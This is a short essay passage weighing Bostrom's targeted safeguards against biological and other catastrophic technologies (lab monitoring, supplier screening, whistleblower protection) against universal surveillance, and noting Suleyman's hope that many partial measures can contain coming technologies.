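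Bostrom recommends a similar start. He would track important biological materials and equipment, monitor scientists in certain laboratories, check the customers of biotechnology suppliers (as DNA screening does) and protect whistleblowers. These measures are much cheaper than watching everybody, and governments can repeal them if they fail. Suleyman hopes that enough such measures together will contain the coming technologies, but Bostrom warns that they protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

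For known dangers, the case for partial measures is stronger than the case for the Panopticon. Biological weapons still require skill and nuclear weapons still require scarce material, so inspectors and suppliers have something to check. If someone discovered a way to cause mass destruction with household goods, those checks would fail, and the Panopticon might be the only protection. But it would have to be almost perfect, and governments would have to build it before they knew they needed it.
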